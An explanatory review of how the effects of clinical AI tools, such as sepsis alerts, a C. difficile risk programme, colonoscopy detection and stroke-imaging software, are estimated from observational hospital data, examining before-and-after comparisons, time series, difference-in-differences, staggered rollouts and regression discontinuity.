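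*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from 1 January 2021 to 6 December 2022 with 1,152 from the alert's introduction to 30 April 2023. The in-hospital death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. Chance could explain this fall of 0.8 percentage points, since an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 1.1. The published fall is larger, at 1.9 points (interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 17% in relative terms, because the researchers compared the 9.5% with 11.4%, their forecast of the death rate without the alert.

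They made the forecast with a Bayesian structural time-series model, a method that Google researchers developed and that analysts often use to measure the effect of advertising on sales. In its basic form it has two equations:

yₜ = μₜ + βxₜ + εₜ

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + δₜ + ηₜ

Here yₜ is the death rate in month t, μₜ is its underlying level, and δₜ is the slope of the trend, which can itself drift. The term xₜ stands for the recorded characteristics of that month and its patients, β is the weight given to each, and εₜ and ηₜ are random errors. The characteristics included age, sex, other illnesses, COVID-19 infection, an organ-failure score, the number of emergency patients and the season. The researchers estimated the weights and the trend from the months before go-live. They then used the characteristics of the later months to simulate 1,000 forecasts. The forecasts averaged 11.4%, and 95% of them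 lay between 9.8% and 13.0%. The actual death rate was 9.5%, just below that range.

More than half of the reported benefit, 1.1 of the 1.9 points, therefore comes from a rise in deaths that the model predicted but that did not happen. Some rise was plausible, because the months after go-live were mostly winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But the "before" period included only two January-to-April periods and one full December, all during the pandemic. Adjusting for COVID-19 infection helps, but two pandemic winters are a weak basis for predicting deaths in the winter of 2022–23.

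Boussina and colleagues could rule out some other explanations. Patients in the two periods were similar in age, other illnesses and organ failure, and the departments ran no other improvement programme at the time. The researchers began preparing nurses about six months before the alert went live, which may have improved care early and made the measured benefit smaller. They acknowledged that they had no comparison department without the alert.

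A change in which patients counted as septic is harder to exclude. The number of septic patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. Winter may explain the rise, but the alert may also have contributed, because patients were counted only if staff had taken a blood culture and ordered at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. At the earlier rate there would have been about 1,040 patients after go-live, 110 fewer than were counted. On the pessimistic assumption that the extra 110 were mild cases brought in by the alert, with a 2% risk of death, the expected death rate would fall from 11.4% to 10.5% and the apparent benefit would roughly halve. The median organ-failure score was the same in both periods, but that can happen even when a tenth of the patients are milder cases.

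The number of alerts is another reason for doubt. A fall of 1.9 points among 1,152 patients would mean about 22 lives saved. The departments' nurses received about 235 alerts a month, or some 1,100 in all, and in earlier tests about one in five of the model's warnings was correct. If that rate held, the alerts identified about 225 patients with sepsis. At the average risk, 26 of them would have died, so the alerts would have had to prevent 22 of those 26 deaths. The true effect may have been larger than this suggests if the alerted patients were sicker than average or the project made staff more watchful with everyone, but the lower end of the interval, about three or four lives, is still easier to believe than 22.

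Staff did complete the sepsis bundle, a set of tests and treatments that includes antibiotics within three hours, more often than forecast, for 53.4% of patients rather than 48.4% (a rise of 5.0 points, interval 2.4 to 8.0). Patients whose nurses promised to notify a doctor received antibiotics about seven hours sooner than those whose nurses suspected no infection, but less than an hour sooner than those whose nurses answered that tests or treatment were already under way. The researchers offer the seven-hour difference as a possible reason for the fall in deaths, but the nurses' answers may mainly reflect which patients already looked infected.

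Bundle completion rose at both hospitals, but deaths fell significantly only at the safety-net hospital. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the specialist hospital may have had illnesses that early treatment could not overcome. They also warn that staff may have followed the alerts because they knew researchers were watching, and could become less diligent later, which five months of data cannot rule out.

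The San Diego group later added a language model to COMPOSER. When the sepsis score is uncertain, the language model assesses 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes the new version and repeats the 17% figure for the original. Boussina and colleagues had called for randomised trials at several centres to check that result.

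### Fewer deaths and fewer sepsis cases with Epic's model

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), a preprint, reports a larger relative fall in deaths. It evaluates the Early Detection of Sepsis Model made by Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to many US hospitals. Clinicians in one health system could see the model's output from 21 August 2024. The researchers compared 86,884 hospital stays from 3 June 2023 to 20 August 2024 with 14,254 from 21 August to 26 December 2024. They trained models on the earlier stays and used them to predict what would have happened to the later patients without the alert.

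| Outcome | Predicted without the alert | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Long hospital stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Received antibiotics | 47.04% | 43.52% |

All three differences had p-values below 0.001. Chance variation in the observed death rate gives an interval of about 1.03% to 1.39%, well below the predicted rate. That interval does not account for error in the prediction, which is the larger concern.

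The gap is about 87 fewer deaths, a third of the hospital deaths the models had predicted. Sepsis contributes to roughly one in three hospital deaths in the United States (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). If the same share applied here, the alert would have had to prevent almost every death involving sepsis to account for the gap.

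Recorded sepsis also fell, as did deaths, long stays and antibiotic use in the unadjusted comparison (all p ≤ 0.002). The death rate covered all inpatients, so a change in who received the sepsis label could not have lowered it directly. An alert might reduce recorded sepsis if doctors treated infections before they damaged any organs. But healthier patients could also explain all four results, because they would have less sepsis, need fewer antibiotics, go home sooner and die less often.

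The two groups of patients also seem to have differed. The dates and totals imply about 195 stays a day before go-live and 111 a day afterwards, and switching on an alert would not normally reduce inpatient numbers by two-fifths. The later group may have come from fewer wards, or the researchers may have counted stays differently. For example, if they included only patients who had gone home or died by late December, they would have missed some of the longest stays. The earlier period also included a full winter, while the later one ended before January.

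The alert's benefit also depends on whether it warns doctors before they act. Kamran and colleagues tested this with an earlier version of Epic's model, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of them. They evaluated the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

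| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers removed the predictions made after doctors had acted, the model did no better than guessing. The doctors' orders had been raising its AUROC. For example, the model used antibiotics as an input, and a patient on antibiotics is more likely to have an infection.

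Records also contain less information early in a stay, which explains part of the drop. A simpler model that ignored doctors' orders became less accurate too, falling from 0.60 to 0.51. But Epic's model fell further, and it did worse before the orders than after them even when Kamran and colleagues compared patients with similar amounts of data.

A warning that appears after a doctor orders antibiotics cannot have caused the order. If deaths fall at a hospital where most correct warnings arrive that late, something else probably explains most of the fall. COMPOSER's designers partly avoided this problem by suppressing the alert once staff had started the sepsis bundle.

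Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the first version used fixed weights, while the second is trained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 at four health systems, along with many false alarms. The Michigan result cannot be assumed to apply to version 2, but a high AUROC does not show that the warnings came before treatment. A hospital that credits the model with saving lives should compare the times of the warnings with the times of the treatment orders.

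### An infection programme with no clear effect

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics have disturbed the gut. Its spores survive alcohol hand gel, so staff must wash with soap and water. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, a model estimated each inpatient's risk every morning. For high-risk patients on ten units, an alert prompted clinicians to order a handwashing sign for the door and to reconsider antibiotics. Pharmacists throughout the hospital saw a high-risk flag when they reviewed medicines, and doctors on the research team checked the records of the patients at highest risk.

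*Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* compared 39,046 hospital stays from September 2021 to August 2022 with 40,515 from 2023. The comparison left out the four-month roll-out, so the midpoints of the two periods were 16 months apart instead of 12, which gave other things more time to change.

COVID-19 accounted for 6.4% of stays in the first period and 2.4% in the second. Many COVID-19 patients had no recent hospital stay or recorded long-term illness, so they had a lower risk of *C. difficile*. Without adjustment, the infection rate rose by 0.67, from 4.98 to 5.65 per 10,000 patient-days. The researchers then matched each later stay to a similar earlier one, using characteristics including age, sex, ward, month, COVID-19 and recent hospital stays. The rate in the matched earlier group was 5.76, so the adjusted result was a fall of 0.11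 (interval from 1.43 lower to 1.18 higher). The researchers acknowledged that the matching might not have removed all the effects of the pandemic.

That interval runs from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 20%, so it does not rule out that the programme prevented infections. The team had set the alert to catch 31% of the patients who would later become infected. If the programme prevented 30% of those infections, the total would fall by only about 9%, or half an infection per 10,000 patient-days, which the study was too small to detect. Simulations run beforehand had put the chance of detecting a reduction at 95% if the programme was at least 30% effective, but the final interval was too wide to be consistent with that figure.

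Antibiotic use changed more clearly. Days of treatment with piperacillin-tazobactam, a broad-spectrum antibiotic, fell from 59.2 to 49.6 per 1,000 patient-days, a drop of 9.6 (interval 6.3 to 12.9). Use fell by 16.8% (interval 8.0% to 24.6%) among high-risk patients but did not change significantly among low-risk patients. This makes a hospital-wide cause less likely, but it does not rule out another antibiotic campaign aimed at the sickest patients, and the researchers said overlapping initiatives may have contributed.

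Staff behaviour fits this pattern. Observers found that few people followed the handwashing signs, and 6 of the 17 clinicians interviewed tended to ignore the alerts. All seven pharmacists interviewed had contacted clinicians because of the flag.

The researchers gave two reasons for not randomising. The first was that infections spread, so what staff do for one patient can affect another. Suppose two groups of patients would each have ten infections, and the AI programme is introduced for one of them. Extra handwashing prevents four infections in that group and, because staff carry fewer spores between rooms, two in the other. Comparing six infections with eight would show a difference of two, although the programme prevented six. The second reason was that randomising wards would not solve the problem, because patients and clinicians move between wards and would take new habits with them.

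These are good reasons not to randomise within one hospital, but they do not rule out assigning the programme to only some hospitals, or randomising the order in which hospitals start. Few patients and staff move between hospitals, so there would be less spillover. The Michigan team had only one hospital and listed randomised trials among the next steps.

### An apparent harm in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Randomised trials have generally found that this rate rises when AI marks suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who had been using AI performed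 without it.

Four Polish centres introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomised trial called ACCEPT. The system switched on and off automatically, running on some days and not others, so every centre still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before AI with 648 from the three months after it, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

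The researchers suspected that doctors had come to rely on the AI and searched less carefully without it. They cited an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI support.

The suspension of Poland's national screening programme on 1 January 2022 seriously complicated the study. It freed time, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, suggested that a heavier workload might have tired or hurried the doctors. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, which partly replaced screening work, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than those figures imply.

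A stronger objection is that the mix of patients changed. People from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas. The later patients were younger (median age 59, down from 62), although more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The adjustment split patients into only two age groups, at 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

Regression to the mean probably explains part of the pattern across centres. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. It is a weaker explanation for the overall result, because they did not choose the four centres for their high rates. But that centre had a large influence on the result. Without it, the published counts give a fall from 24.7% to 20.2%, with an interval from a 9.5-point fall to a 0.6-point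 rise.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted examinations, about 3 points more than in unassisted examinations over the same months, though chance could explain that gap (interval from 1.5 points lower to 7.5 higher). Budzyń and colleagues argue that using AI may have made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, which would make AI look more helpful in randomised trials than it is. The same figures could also arise if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Detection would then be lower than before with or without AI, even if AI helped in the later period.

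In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In December 2025, the journal printed letters about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, but argued that doctors might be shifting their attention to other parts of the task, which need not be harmful. They recommended regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń and Romańczyk, replying with Mori, were more cautious than in the interview. They described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for studies to find out whether the effect was genuine.

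A Norwegian study did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors' detection rate rose while they used AI, but after adjustment it also did not differ significantly between the first and last periods.

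For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times those before it (interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though the two studies' intervals overlap. The studies also differed in the AI system used and the outcome measured. The Norwegian researchers counted polyps by size, without laboratory confirmation that they were adenomas. Neither study had a control group, so an unrelated improvement could have hidden a loss of skill in the Norwegian one. The Norwegian result weakens the case that AI quickly deskills experienced doctors, but does not rule out that it does.

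### The same bias can suggest benefit or harm

The Epic sepsis results and the Polish colonoscopy results point in opposite directions, but a change to lower-risk patients could explain much of both. If healthier patients happened to arrive after an AI system went live, fewer would die of sepsis, and the system would appear to save lives even if it did nothing. Fewer would also have adenomas to find, which would make it look as if a colonoscopy system had made the doctors worse. A reader who rejects the Polish finding because the patients may have changed would need to apply the same test to the Epic finding.

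Adjustment affected the four results very differently:

| Study | Change without adjustment | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | Deaths down 0.8 points | Deaths down 1.9 points |
| Epic's model | Deaths lower | Deaths down 0.6 points |
| *C. difficile* programme | Infections up 0.67 per 10,000 patient-days | Infections down 0.11 per 10,000 patient-days |
| Polish colonoscopy | Odds of finding an adenoma down 30% | Odds down 31% |

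The COMPOSER and *C. difficile* conclusions depend heavily on the adjustment. Adjustment barely changed the Polish estimate, but this is only modestly reassuring, because the adjusted and unadjusted estimates both lacked the same information about the waiting-list patients.

The clearest evidence in the four studies is about what staff did. San Diego's nurses and doctors completed the sepsis bundle more often, and Michigan's clinicians prescribed less piperacillin-tazobactam to the patients the model had flagged. Both changes were close to what the AI prompted staff to do, so fewer outside events could have caused them than could have changed the number of deaths or infections.

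Each sepsis alert had a single go-live date, the *C. difficile* programme had a single roll-out, and the four Polish centres all started within three weeks of one another. A single event around the start date, such as the suspension of screening, could therefore affect every patient in the later group. To separate the effect of AI from that of the suspension, Budzyń and colleagues would have needed detection rates from Polish centres that stopped screening on the same day but had not introduced AI.

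## Adding a control group or a time series: stroke imaging in England

An evaluator who doubts that last year's figure is a fair guide to this year can look for a better comparison. The hospital's results over many earlier months may reveal a trend to project forward. Results from hospitals that didn't use the AI may show how much outcomes changed without it over the same period.

### Projecting the old trend forward

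For an interrupted time series, the analyst needs the outcome at many points before the go-live date and several after it, usually month by month. The analyst fits a line to the earlier months, extends it past the go-live date and measures how far the later results lie from it. The usual equation is:

yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the outcome in month t, T is the month of go-live, and Dₜ is 0 before go-live and 1 afterwards. The starting level is a, the old monthly trend is b, and εₜ is random error. The immediate jump at go-live is c, and d is the change in the slope. Without the AI, the expected outcome is a + bt. Subtracting that from the fitted line leaves the estimated effect:

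effect in month t = c + d(t − T)

If waiting times drop by 3 minutes at once and then by an extra half minute each month, the estimated effect after six months is −3 − (0.5 × 6) = −6 minutes.

The key assumption is that the old trend would have continued. Under that assumption, the estimate for the invented hospital was 35 fewer deaths. If the decline had been about to stop, the correct estimate would have been 60, and if it had been about to double in speed, only 10. Earlier data can show how steady the decline was, but not whether it would have continued.

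The method's estimate also includes the effects of anything else that began around the go-live date. The alert prevented only 20 of those 35 deaths. The other 15 are the net result of the new nurses, the hospice transfers and the sicker patients.

Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, describe a hypothetical organisation whose outcomes were already improving before it launched an AI system. Average outcomes were better after the launch than before, but worse than if the earlier trend had continued, so the system appears to have done harm. They want evaluators without a control group to report at least the earlier trend and any change in who the organisation served.

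A hospital in Palma, Spain, had more than eight years of earlier data when it replaced a rule-based sepsis alert with an AI model in spring 2019. In *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis*, Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026) found that the average cost of a sepsis admission fell by 7.1%, from €26,517 to €24,630. In their time series, costs were already falling by €129 a quarter before the switch. They dropped by a further €1,550 when the model was introduced, but the interval for that drop ranged from a fall of €3,125 to a rise of €24. The quarterly trend did not clearly change.

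The COVID-19 pandemic reached the hospital about eleven months later, which left roughly four quarterly figures for estimating the new slope. Costs jumped by about €5,100 when the pandemic began, and after the pandemic they fell much faster than they had before it. Giglio and colleagues thought that fuller use of the AI might have contributed to the faster fall, but they could not separate its effect from that of the hospital's return to normal.

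In another analysis, the same researchers estimated that the AI period had reduced costs by 26.1%. This is much larger than the raw fall of 7.1%, mainly because the model estimated that costs were otherwise rising by 4.7% a year. The larger saving depends on that rise, but the time series had shown quarterly costs falling before the AI arrived. The two models adjusted for different things, which may explain some of the conflict.

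A similar hospital without the AI would have helped here, because it would also have gone through the pandemic. The researchers could not find one with comparable cost data.

### Subtracting the change at other hospitals

In a difference-in-differences analysis, evaluators take the change at the sites with the AI and subtract the change at sites without it:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

A stands for the AI sites, C for the comparison sites, and 1 and 2 for the two periods. Lasting differences between the groups cancel, as do events that changed both groups equally. The groups can start at different levels, but the analyst has to assume that both would have changed by the same amount without the AI. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption.

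The NHS used this method to evaluate stroke software called Brainomix 360 Stroke. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. In some patients, a specialist can remove the clot through a thin tube, a procedure called thrombectomy. Nearly three-quarters of stroke patients in England first go to their nearest hospital that can give clot-dissolving drugs. Most of those hospitals cannot perform thrombectomy, so doctors there have to recognise the blocked artery on a scan and quickly transfer the patient to one that can. The software estimates the damage on brain scans, looks for blocked arteries and lets doctors at both hospitals see the images.

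According to NHS England's *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations*, the evaluators did not randomise because some hospitals already had this software or a competitor's, and staff resisted switching products or waiting for a trial. The evaluators instead planned a before-and-after study that also used outcomes from some matched hospitals without the software.

The interim report showed that thrombectomy had become more common, but it was unclear whether the AI had caused the rise or whether thrombectomy was increasing nationwide. The programme's Evaluation Advisory Group, which included academics and representatives of NICE, asked for the final report to investigate this.

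*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) used the national stroke audit to compare 26 hospitals that received the software with England's other 81 acute stroke hospitals. The "before" period ran from January 2019 to February 2020, and the "after" period from January 2022 to February 2023. Using the same calendar months in both periods removes most of the effect of the seasons.

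| Share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hospitals given the software | 2.3% | 4.6% | +2.3 points |
| 81 comparison hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% | +1.0 point |
| Difference between the groups | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | +1.3 points |

The AI's estimated effect is 2.3 percentage points in a simple before-and-after comparison but 1.3 in the controlled comparison, because the rate also rose by a point elsewhere. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) gives only the doubling from 2.3% to 4.6% in its list of results.

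The patient counts in the journal article do not match its percentages. For the later period, it lists 751 of 15,428 patients at the 26 hospitals and 2,410 of 89,900 elsewhere, which gives 4.9% and 2.7%. The printed totals seem to leave out the patients who had the procedure. Adding them back gives totals of 16,179 and 92,310, and rates of 4.6% and 2.6%, which match the published percentages. The article also uses the total of 16,179 in its results for clot-dissolving drugs at the 26 hospitals. The table therefore uses the published percentages, which are more reliable than those calculated from the printed totals.

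### What the odds ratio adds

Nagaratnam and colleagues tested the difference between the groups with an interaction odds ratio, which compares how much the odds of thrombectomy grew in each group. The odds are the number of patients who had the procedure divided by the number who did not, so the printed counts are the right ones for this calculation:

| | Odds before | Odds after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
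| 26 hospitals | 376 ÷ 15,969 = 0.0235 | 751 ÷ 15,428 = 0.0487 | 2.067 times |
| 81 hospitals | 1,431 ÷ 88,712 = 0.0161 | 2,410 ÷ 89,900 = 0.0268 | 1.662 times |

Dividing 2.067 by 1.662 gives 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.43), where 1 would mean equal proportional growth. The odds therefore grew by a factor 24% larger at the hospitals given the software.

The odds ratio implies a smaller effect than 1.3 points. If the odds at the 26 hospitals had risen 1.662-fold, as they did at the comparison hospitals, the later rate would have been about 3.8%. The actual rate was 4.6%, which leaves 0.9 points for the AI after rounding. The 1.3-point estimate instead adds the comparison hospitals' one-point rise to the starting rate, which gives an expected rate of 3.3%.

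One calculation assumes that, without the software, both groups would have gained the same number of percentage points. The other assumes that their odds of thrombectomy would have grown by the same proportion. The results differ because the 26 hospitals started with a higher rate. Among their 16,179 later patients, the software would account for about 210 extra thrombectomies on the first assumption and 140 on the second, compared with 380 in the simple before-and-after comparison. National growth in thrombectomy services could plausibly have added more points where the rate was already higher, so the second estimate, 0.9 percentage points, is more cautious. The interval around the odds ratio corresponds to roughly 0.3 to 1.3 points.

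That interval is probably too narrow. It can be reproduced from the eight counts in the table, so its calculation treats every patient as independent. A correlation of about 0.002 between patients at the same hospital in the same period would widen the interval enough to include 1. With that correlation, individual hospitals' thrombectomy rates would typically differ from their group's pattern by a little under one percentage point, which is plausible when hospitals are expanding a new service at different speeds.

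### Testing the comparison

Many of the comparison hospitals also adopted AI. Five of the 81 used stroke software, from Brainomix or another company, at the end of the "before" period, and 56 did at the end of the "after" period. Wilkinson (2025), in *NHS AI tool doubles life-saving thrombectomy rates for stroke patients*, nevertheless described them as hospitals "without the software". If AI increases thrombectomy rates, some of the one-point rise at those hospitals was due to AI. Subtracting the whole rise therefore lowers the estimate, and the software's true effect could be larger than 1.3 points.

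The share of hospitals using AI rose from 6% to 69% in the comparison group and from none to all of the other 26, an increase 37 percentage points larger. If that difference explained the whole 1.3 points, going from no AI to full use would add 1.3 ÷ 0.37 = 3.5 points. That is more than the entire rise at the 26 hospitals, so thrombectomy would have had to become less common there without AI. More likely, many comparison hospitals started late in the period or used the software less, or something besides the software helped the 26.

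The NHS selected the 26 hospitals to represent different kinds of rural and urban stroke services, not at random. They belonged to only four regional networks, so a change in one network could affect several hospitals. Staffing, for example, seems to matter, since patients at these hospitals whose strokes began on a Saturday had 0.56 times the odds of thrombectomy of those whose strokes began on a Friday, after adjustment for severity and other characteristics. If one of the networks extended its thrombectomy hours in the 22 months between the two periods, any resulting rise in thrombectomies would look like an effect of AI.

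The COVID-19 pandemic began in the same gap. Nagaratnam and colleagues argue that it would have affected both groups of hospitals, but its effects cancel out only if they were the same size in both. The researchers also had no details of individual patients at the comparison hospitals. If the 26 hospitals began to receive more patients with severe strokes, who are more likely to need a thrombectomy, the researchers could not have adjusted for this.

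Eight of the study's 21 authors declared links to Brainomix. Four were employees with share options, another had share options, and three had consulting agreements. The evaluation body, Health Innovation Oxford and Thames Valley, carried out the analysis with clinical investigators independent of the company. The three authors who directly checked the underlying data declared no competing interests. These safeguards make deliberate distortion less of a concern, but they cannot correct for a difference between the hospitals.

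Even with these doubts, the controlled comparison is much more informative than the doubling. It partly answers the advisory group's question by showing that thrombectomy was increasing across England and increased somewhat more at the hospitals that received the software. It is less clear how much of the extra increase came from the AI itself, and the evaluators used interviews to help separate the AI's effect from that of the software's image-sharing function.

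### Why the larger patient-level result is weaker

The researchers also compared patients within the 26 hospitals. From January 2022, staff used the software for 15,377 of 28,670 patients (53.6%) with strokes caused by a blocked artery. The thrombectomy rate was 5.9% among patients for whom staff used the software and 3.4% among the others. After adjustment for age, stroke severity, earlier disability, hospital and other characteristics, the odds of thrombectomy were 1.57 times as high with the software as without it (interval 1.33 to 1.86).

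A national trend cannot easily explain this gap, because both groups were treated at the same hospitals over the same period. The main problem is how patients came to be in each group. At some hospitals, doctors may have had to send scans to the software themselves. They would have had more reason to do so when they already suspected a blocked artery, and patients with a suspected blockage were also more likely to need a thrombectomy.

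The recorded characteristics fit this explanation. Patients assessed with the software had more severe strokes and less disability before the stroke, both of which made thrombectomy more likely. The researchers also used propensity score weighting. They estimated each patient's chance of being assessed with the software, then weighted the patients so that the two groups had similar recorded characteristics. The odds ratio fell to 1.29 (interval 1.05 to 1.58). Neither method could adjust for a doctor's unrecorded suspicion.

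The results for clot-dissolving drugs give a stronger reason for caution. Patients assessed with the software had 1.99 times the odds of receiving these drugs, after adjustment. If the software had caused that difference, the treatment rate at the 26 hospitals should have risen relative to the rate elsewhere. Instead, it fell from 15.0% to 13.2%, while the comparison hospitals' rate fell from 10.0% to 9.2%. The interaction odds ratio was 0.94 (interval 0.88 to 1.01), showing no sign of a benefit. The simplest explanation is that doctors tended to use the software for patients who were already good candidates for urgent treatment, which would also inflate the thrombectomy result.

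Selection could affect the transfer times too. Among patients sent to a specialist centre for thrombectomy, the median time at the first hospital was 128 minutes with the software and 192 minutes without it. The software may have saved some of those 64 minutes, but doctors may also have used it more often when the diagnosis was clear and they were already moving quickly.

The effect on thrombectomy appeared larger at hospitals that had to transfer patients (odds ratio 2.34) than at specialist centres (1.28). Nagaratnam and colleagues see this as a sign that the software helps most where expertise is scarce. That is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if doctors at the smaller hospitals were more selective about whose scans they sent.

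### Using a staggered rollout

Evaluators can no longer repeat the English comparison with hospitals that have no AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. group shows how AI can assist in stroke intervention*, all 100 NHS stroke services that regularly admit patients had AI stroke-imaging software by summer 2024. When every site will get a system, evaluators can still compare sites that have started using it with sites that haven't yet.

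In a staggered rollout, sites that are still waiting act as the control group for those that have started. Suppose ward A gets an alert in January, ward B in April and ward C in July. From January to March, the analyst can compare the change on ward A with the changes on B and C. From April to June, only ward C is left as a control, and from July there is none. A winter outbreak or a new national policy also affects the waiting wards, so it is less likely to mislead the analyst than if every ward had started on the same day. The analyst still has to assume that early and late starters would have changed alike without the alert. That would be doubtful if the best-run wards volunteered to go first.

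Wards that already have the alert can be poor controls for wards that start later. Suppose the alert prevents two deaths a month on a ward at first and four once nurses have learned to use it. If ward A reaches four just as ward B starts with two, monthly deaths fall by two on both wards. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated effect of zero, although the alert is working on both wards. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each site only with sites that have not yet started using the alert.

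*An AI-Powered Precision Patient Tracking System for Interdepartmental Patient Identification and Recall* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used one of these methods to evaluate a system at a hospital in Shenzhen, China. The system searches patients' records for abnormal results that need follow-up by another department, and staff then decide whom to call back. Nine departments began using it at different times between March and October 2025. The estimated change in monthly outpatient numbers was −2.5%, with an interval from −11.2% to +7.0%.

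The researchers had 21 months of data but could estimate the effect only from the March to September 2025 results, because no department was still waiting after that. Some departments had only two months of earlier data, too few to show whether their trends had been parallel. The system recorded 9,525 patients who returned after staff contacted them, but its records can't show how many would have come back anyway. With only nine departments, the study could have missed a useful increase.

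A rollout with a very small pilot gives even less information. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, researchers tried to use difference-in-differences to evaluate an AI scribe in emergency departments. The AI group had only two or three clinicians during the first period, and they were already using the scribe. They finished their notes 8.6 hours sooner than their colleagues, while AI users after the wider rollout finished 3.6 hours sooner. The resulting estimate was +5.1 hours (p = 0.337), which could be misread as evidence that the scribe slowed clinicians down. It shows only that the gap was smaller in the wider group than among the first few users. To estimate the scribe's effect, the researchers would have needed the same clinicians' times from before they had it.

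### Comparing patients just above and below an alert threshold

Many alerts appear only when a patient's risk score reaches a set number. This makes another comparison possible, called regression discontinuity. If the threshold is 65, patients who score 64.8 and 65.2 are probably very similar, and a slightly different blood pressure reading could have put either of them on the other side. Only one of them triggers the alert. The analyst plots the outcome against the score, fits a line on each side of 65 and measures the gap where the lines meet the threshold:

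effect at the threshold = expected outcome just above it − expected outcome just below it

Patients on both sides of the alert threshold are in hospital over the same period, so background trends and new nurses affect both groups. The main assumption is that without the alert, risk would rise smoothly through the threshold. The method also fails if staff can adjust a patient's score to trigger or avoid the alert.

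*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied this method at Stanford Hospital in California. An Epic Systems model scored patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a score reached 65, the nurse and doctor received an alert to meet and work through a checklist. The researchers studied 9,938 patients but based their main estimate on the 963 whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold.

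At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who needed an emergency response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 20.1). The researchers looked for a similar gap among patients whose scores staff could not see, including patients on the same wards before the alert. The difference was 2.7 points in the other direction, which chance could explain (interval from 3.7 lower to 9.1 higher). This supports the main result, because a gap caused by the scores themselves rather than the alert should have appeared among these patients too.

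The size of the effect is very uncertain. When the researchers included patients more than 9 points from the threshold, the interval included zero. A narrow range keeps the patients similar but leaves fewer of them, while a wide range relies more on the fitted lines being correct. The estimated change in deaths was close to zero, at −0.4 points (interval from 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher).

Part of the main outcome also depended on staff decisions. If a doctor and nurse had already met because of the alert, they may have felt less need to call the emergency team, even if the patient was no better. The estimate applies only to patients near a score of 65, so it cannot show whether the alert helped those who scored 90.

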